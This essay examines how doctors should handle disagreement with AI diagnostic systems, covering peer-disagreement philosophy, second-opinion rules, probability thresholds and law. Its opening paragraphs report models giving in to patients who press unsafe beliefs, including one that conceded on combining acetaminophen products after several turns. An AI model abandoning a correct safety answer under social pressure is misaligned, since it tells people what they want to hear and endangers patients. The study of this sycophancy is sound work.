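Instructions to work independently or avoid sycophancy do not always work. Everett and colleagues' system did not follow its instruction to work independently. *MedPRESS* (2026), a test of how models respond to patients who press unsafe beliefs, describes a model whose instructions were meant to prevent sycophancy. When asked about taking two products that both contained acetaminophen, the model gave safe answers for three turns, so a test with a single objection would have passed it. It gave in when the patient then cited outside evidence and challenged it directly.

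Larger models tend to resist pressure better. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested 20 model versions on ten patient records under five levels of increasing pressure. The smaller models failed more often as the pressure rose, and even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, two of the most capable models tested, occasionally gave in. Activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it produces an answer, brought two small models up to roughly the level of models at least ten times their size. Ten records are too few to show how well this would work across a hospital, and a method that makes a model less likely to give in also needs testing on cases where the doctor is right.

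Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that asking the doctor for reasons would be an easier improvement. A sound explanation made GPT-4o more likely to correct its own errors and made its stated confidence more informative. Asking for reasons would not stop the model from accepting a plausible but mistaken argument. To guard against that, the doctor needs to see the model's first answer next to its revised one, with the fact or argument that changed it. If all the doctor said between the two answers was "I am the specialist and I disagree," the doctor should not count the new answer as support.

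## Proposed rules for settling a disagreement

Sometimes a doctor and an AI system still give different diagnoses after the doctor has read the system's reasons and answered them, and the patient needs treatment anyway. Philosophers, ethicists and lawyers have proposed rules for what the doctor should do next. These rules depend partly on whether the doctor should treat the system as a peer (a colleague of equal standing), a superior or an instrument.

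### Peer, superior or instrument

Clinicians themselves disagree about how expert AI is. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025) reports interviews with people who diagnose skin cancer. Some compared a second opinion from AI to one from a more expert colleague, others to one from a peer or a less expert colleague.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) argues that clinicians cannot transfer their accountability to a tool, because a tool cannot make moral judgments. According to the review *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025), most writers hold that physicians will keep their authority and remain responsible for what they do.

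But responsibility for a decision doesn't determine whose judgment to believe. A doctor will trust a thermometer over a hand on the forehead, even though the thermometer has no responsibility for the patient. Likewise, an AI system can be an instrument that bears no blame and still be more likely than the doctor to be right.

Opacity alone does not make a system unfit to advise. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) points out that experts who recognize a lesion at a glance often cannot explain how, and that their colleagues rely on such judgments every day. But a doctor can question a radiologist and hold them accountable.

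### When peers disagree

The philosophical debate is about people who are equally good at a task and have the same evidence but reach different answers. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends mentally calculate their equal shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45, and in the past they have been right equally often. Christensen and Adam Elga argue that both should become much less confident. On Elga's "equal weight" view, each friend should judge the other's reliability by how reliable the other seemed before the dispute, and may not lower that estimate merely because they disagree.

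Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores how well each friend reasoned. If $43 is the correct answer, the friend who got it has better grounds for confidence. But the friend who made the mistake may feel just as sure.

Elga's rule stops a doctor from calling a system unreliable just because it gave an unwelcome answer. Kelly's objection helps explain why Adam Hart was entitled to hold firm in Henderson, since anyone in the room could check the dialysis catheter.

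Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*, brought the debate into medical AI. They imagined a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently with similar confidence. In a passage quoted in *The Deception of Certainty*, they asked how much weight the dermatologist should give the algorithm's diagnosis. They thought deferring would seem reasonable, since the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But they warned that a doctor who cannot see how the algorithm works will struggle to judge how reliable a given diagnosis is.

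### Testing the case for moving toward the system

The argument for moving toward the system's answer has three premises: the system is at least about as reliable as the practitioner on this kind of case, its errors are independent of the practitioner's, and the practitioner has no decisive information that the system lacks.

Overall accuracy does not establish the first premise. The model in the sepsis experiment lost its advantage over doctors on complex patients. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, add that researchers often exaggerate how well AI does against doctors. That complaint is weak for diagnosis from written cases, because the customized GPT-4 system in Everett and colleagues' trial scored 12 points higher on its own than doctors did without AI. It is stronger for treatment, which often has no agreed right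 answer. The most useful figure would be how often the system has been right when it contradicted the hospital's own doctors.

The premise of independent errors matters less for disagreements than it seems to. Suppose a doctor answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a system answers 90 correctly.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Both right** | 72 | 78 |
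| **Only the doctor right** | 8 | 2 |
| **Only the system right** | 18 | 12 |
| **Both wrong** | 2 | 8 |
| **System right when they disagree** | 69% | 86% |
| **Both right when they agree** | 97% | 91% |

When the doctor and the system share most of their errors, a disagreement favors the more accurate one even more strongly. If they were equally accurate, each would be right in half of their disagreements, whether or not they shared errors. Shared errors cause harm when the two agree, because they are then wrong together in eight cases instead of two, and nobody has a reason to check again. Showing the system the doctor's answer before it gives its own makes this problem worse.

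Private information can make the argument wrong in a particular case, as the broken leg does in Meehl's example. But people tend to overrate what they know. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident about their own information. They also put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, so they may have had less information of their own to contribute. These results may not apply to doctors, but one cardiologist gave a similar impression in an interview for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026), saying they would always overrule the system on a gut feeling that something was wrong.

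If all three premises hold, the practitioner could average the two opinions. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a version that adds the two sets of probabilities and rescales them. If a doctor estimated a probability of 20 percent and a system estimated 60 percent, the combined estimate would be 40 percent. The doctor would still have to decide whether 40 percent is enough to justify treatment.

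### Calling in another doctor

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a "rule of disagreement". Under this rule, the doctor makes a diagnosis before consulting the AI system. If the system's output matches the diagnosis, the doctor can go ahead. If it contradicts the diagnosis, the doctor must get a second opinion from another physician.

Their reason concerns the burden of proof, the obligation to justify a decision. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they see that they need more evidence. A doctor who disagrees with an opaque system must either adopt a diagnosis they cannot explain or reject it without being able to show what is wrong with it. Kempt and Nagel compare this to a colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before the two can discuss it. They think the first doctor should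 not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than they want. A sensible doctor would certainly take the dead colleague's diagnosis as a reason to look again, but would not adopt it unexamined. The argument also dates from a time when diagnostic systems mostly gave only an answer. Language models now offer reasons and respond to objections, although the reasons they give may not be what produced the answer.

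In the table's example with independent errors, the rule would require a second doctor in 26 of the 100 cases. To do better than following the system, this doctor would have to be right in more than 18 of the 26. That would be hard, since doctors with the same training tend to miss the same things. But the rule does ensure that someone can explain and answer for the final diagnosis, which was Kempt and Nagel's main concern.

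Kempt and Nagel's rule of getting a second opinion when the AI and the doctor disagree would also be expensive. The heart-scan system EchoGo Pro disagreed with the cardiologist on about 13 percent of scans, which would mean about 8,000 second opinions a year in Britain. Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule gives up some of the time AI could save, and that it makes no sense where there are no doctors. In those places, they would let the need for care outweigh the worry about responsibility.

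Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that doctors need to justify agreement too. A doctor and a system can reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. If a second doctor is needed when an opaque system disagrees with the first, they argue, one is also needed when it agrees. The hospital would then need a second doctor for every case, and using AI would slow diagnosis.

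They are right that agreement needs justification, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In the example with independent errors, the doctor is wrong in 2 of the 74 cases where the two agree and 18 of the 26 where they disagree. A hospital with few spare doctors should have them review the disagreements. It could then have a second doctor review a random sample of the agreements, which would show whether the hospital's cases are closer to the table's first column or its second.

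### Which disagreements deserve an answer

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, try to separate real disagreements from errors using three imaginary breast-cancer patients. In the first case, the doctor has copied down the wrong treatment history. In the second, the system misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a woman with no symptoms. In the third, the doctor finds no cancer but the system finds an early one, and the doctor can see how it reached that result. Kempt and colleagues call only the third case a meaningful disagreement. The first two are a mistake and a malfunction, which are resolved by finding and correcting the error.

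In a meaningful disagreement, the doctor keeps the final say, including the "prerogative to be wrong", but must have reasons for rejecting the system's diagnosis. This seems fair, because it asks no more of the doctor than a colleague's second opinion would.

The test for what counts as meaningful is less convincing. It requires that the doctor be able to follow how the system reached its result. But no doctor could follow the hundreds of weak signs behind the sound heart ranking, and the asthma rule was false even though anyone could read it. Findings are easier to check when doctors can follow them, but one with a good record deserves an answer even when they can't. Kempt and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that even a surprising result can count if the doctor chose to use the system to assess the evidence.

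They also describe two ways such systems can discourage dissent. Doctors may stop suggesting rare diagnoses, a worry they take from Grote and Berens, because a doctor who contradicts the system and is wrong looks worse than one who was wrong without using it. Or doctors may let the system go first and adjust their diagnosis to match, so no disagreement appears in the records.

A rule that adds a burden to every disagreement would strengthen both temptations. It would also give the hospital a reason to adjust the system until it rarely contradicted anyone, removing the findings that made it worth buying. The hospital can reduce the temptations by recording the doctor's diagnosis before showing the system's. It can reduce the risk of over-adjusting the system by tracking how many correct contrary findings it produces.

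### The case against a fixed rule

Pozzi and colleagues reject using one standard procedure for all disagreements. They imagine a system called PE-TER that recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding. The doctor would rather watch the patient closely. Waiting for another physician could be dangerous, and that physician might recommend a third treatment. Always deferring to the system would ignore what the patient has told the doctor about a bad experience with blood thinners, but a doctor who always overruled it would waste the information it provides.

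They suggest that the doctor could instead treat the disagreement as a reason to reconsider, and perhaps choose a short course of blood thinners. That is often good advice, although a compromise can be worse than either original plan. They also reject any standard procedure, which is harder to accept because a doctor alone on a night shift needs some guidance, and a hospital cannot learn from its disagreements if every doctor handles them differently. A rule could specify how to weigh the considerations without dictating the answer.

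### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the finding is right, B the gain from acting on it if it is right, and C the loss from acting on it if it is wrong. Both are measured against what the practitioner would otherwise have done. Acting is worthwhile on average when

pB > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C)

For the patient with the clot, suppose that a full dose of blood thinners would add 60 days of healthy life on average if PE-TER is right, and cost 40 days through bleeding if it is wrong. The threshold is 40 / (60 + 40), or 40 percent. At 28 percent, the figure that the flagged case reached in the earlier calculation about artifacts, treatment would lose an average of 12 days:

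0.28 × 60 − 0.72 × 40 = −12

A cheap check changes the answer. Suppose that a further scan could show for certain whether treatment would help, at a cost equal to 2 days of healthy life, including the effects of the delay. The doctor would then treat only if the scan supported it, for an average gain of

0.28 × 60 − 2 = 14.8 days

With these figures, checking first is better than ignoring the finding whenever p is above about 3 percent (2/60), and better than treating at once whenever p is below 95 percent (1 − 2/40). Even if the scan missed 20 percent of the patients who would benefit and wrongly recommended treatment for 20 percent of the others, the average gain would still be almost 6 days. A finding can therefore be far too weak to justify treatment and still be worth checking.

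By the same calculation, even a perfect second opinion would do more harm than good if this patient lost more than 16.8 days by waiting for the other physician.

A system may be able to estimate p, but B and C depend partly on the patient. Someone who dreads another bleed might put the loss at 60 days instead of 40, which raises the threshold to 50 percent. For a ranking, B also has to account for anyone displaced. If a nurse leaves one patient to see another, the gain is the benefit to the second minus the loss to the first.

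### Adding scrutiny and withdrawing it

Some findings support more scrutiny, such as a heart test, a patrol or a visit to a family, while others support less. For example, a county might value the harm prevented by visiting a child in danger at 90 points and the burden of a needless visit, mostly fear and humiliation for the family, at 10.

| Advice | Gain if right (B) | Loss if wrong (C) | Required probability of being right |
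| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Visit this family** | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| **Drop the planned visit** | 10 | 90 | 90% |

Both rows use a threshold of a 10 percent chance of danger. At that threshold, advice to visit needs to be only 10 percent likely to be right, while advice to drop a visit needs to be 90 percent likely. If the county instead required 80 percent for both, it would ignore a warning about a child with a 50 percent chance of being in danger and cancel a visit to a child with a 20 percent chance.

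The answer depends on counting the burden on the family. If 8 of 100 children are in danger, visiting all of them prevents 720 points of harm but imposes 920 points of burden on the other 92 families, so the visits do more harm than good. If the county counted only its own staff time, at 1 point per needless visit, it would count just 92 points of burden and wrongly conclude that the visits were clearly worthwhile. Its threshold for a visit would fall from a 10 percent chance of danger to about 1 percent. A police department could easily make the same mistake with patrols, because residents bear the burden of being stopped and it does not appear in the police budget.

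Mistaken advice to increase scrutiny is also easier to detect than mistaken advice to reduce it. A needless heart test comes back negative, but if a hospital stops testing a group of patients, it may never learn which of them had a blockage. Advice to withdraw scrutiny therefore needs to meet a higher probability threshold, with stronger evidence for the probability estimate, and the agency should keep checking a random sample of the cases it drops. Extra patrols are a partial exception because of the feedback loop in patrol data.

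ARGUS, the system that Drogt and colleagues studied, is meant to rule out coronary artery disease so that patients can avoid a scan. Seven of the 11 cardiologists and 10 of the 20 patients they interviewed worried that patients with symptoms would want the scan anyway. That wish can be rational. A patient who will lie awake without a scan gains less from skipping it, which raises the threshold for leaving it out.

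### What the law requires

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as Pozzi and colleagues quote it, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able "in any particular situation" to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association also calls for clinicians to be able to override AI.

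Pozzi and colleagues complain that these provisions do not specify when an override is justified. They cite a 2015 roller coaster accident at Alton Towers, an amusement park in England, that seriously injured five people after somebody overrode a computerized safety system. But a law could hardly set a threshold for every disease and every patient, and a hospital could still require staff to state a reason for any override.

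The traditional test in English negligence law is whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, and whether that opinion stands up to logic. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) argues that doctors are not obliged to use a system just because it performs better statistically. It proposes that the duty depend partly on whether the institution has endorsed the system and whether the system meets minimum standards of transparency.

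In practice, doctors may still have to justify departing from a system with a strong record, a possibility raised in *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system* (2022), a study of software for kidney-transplant patients. Ten of the 11 cardiologists in Drogt and colleagues' study thought that the clinician should remain fully responsible for the decision. One of them said that if a strict rule tied each score to an action, the cardiologist would no longer be responsible. That seems right, because a hospital that requires its doctors to follow a score should answer for the result. Where doctors are free to reject a score, they should record their reason when they do, before anyone knows the patient's outcome.
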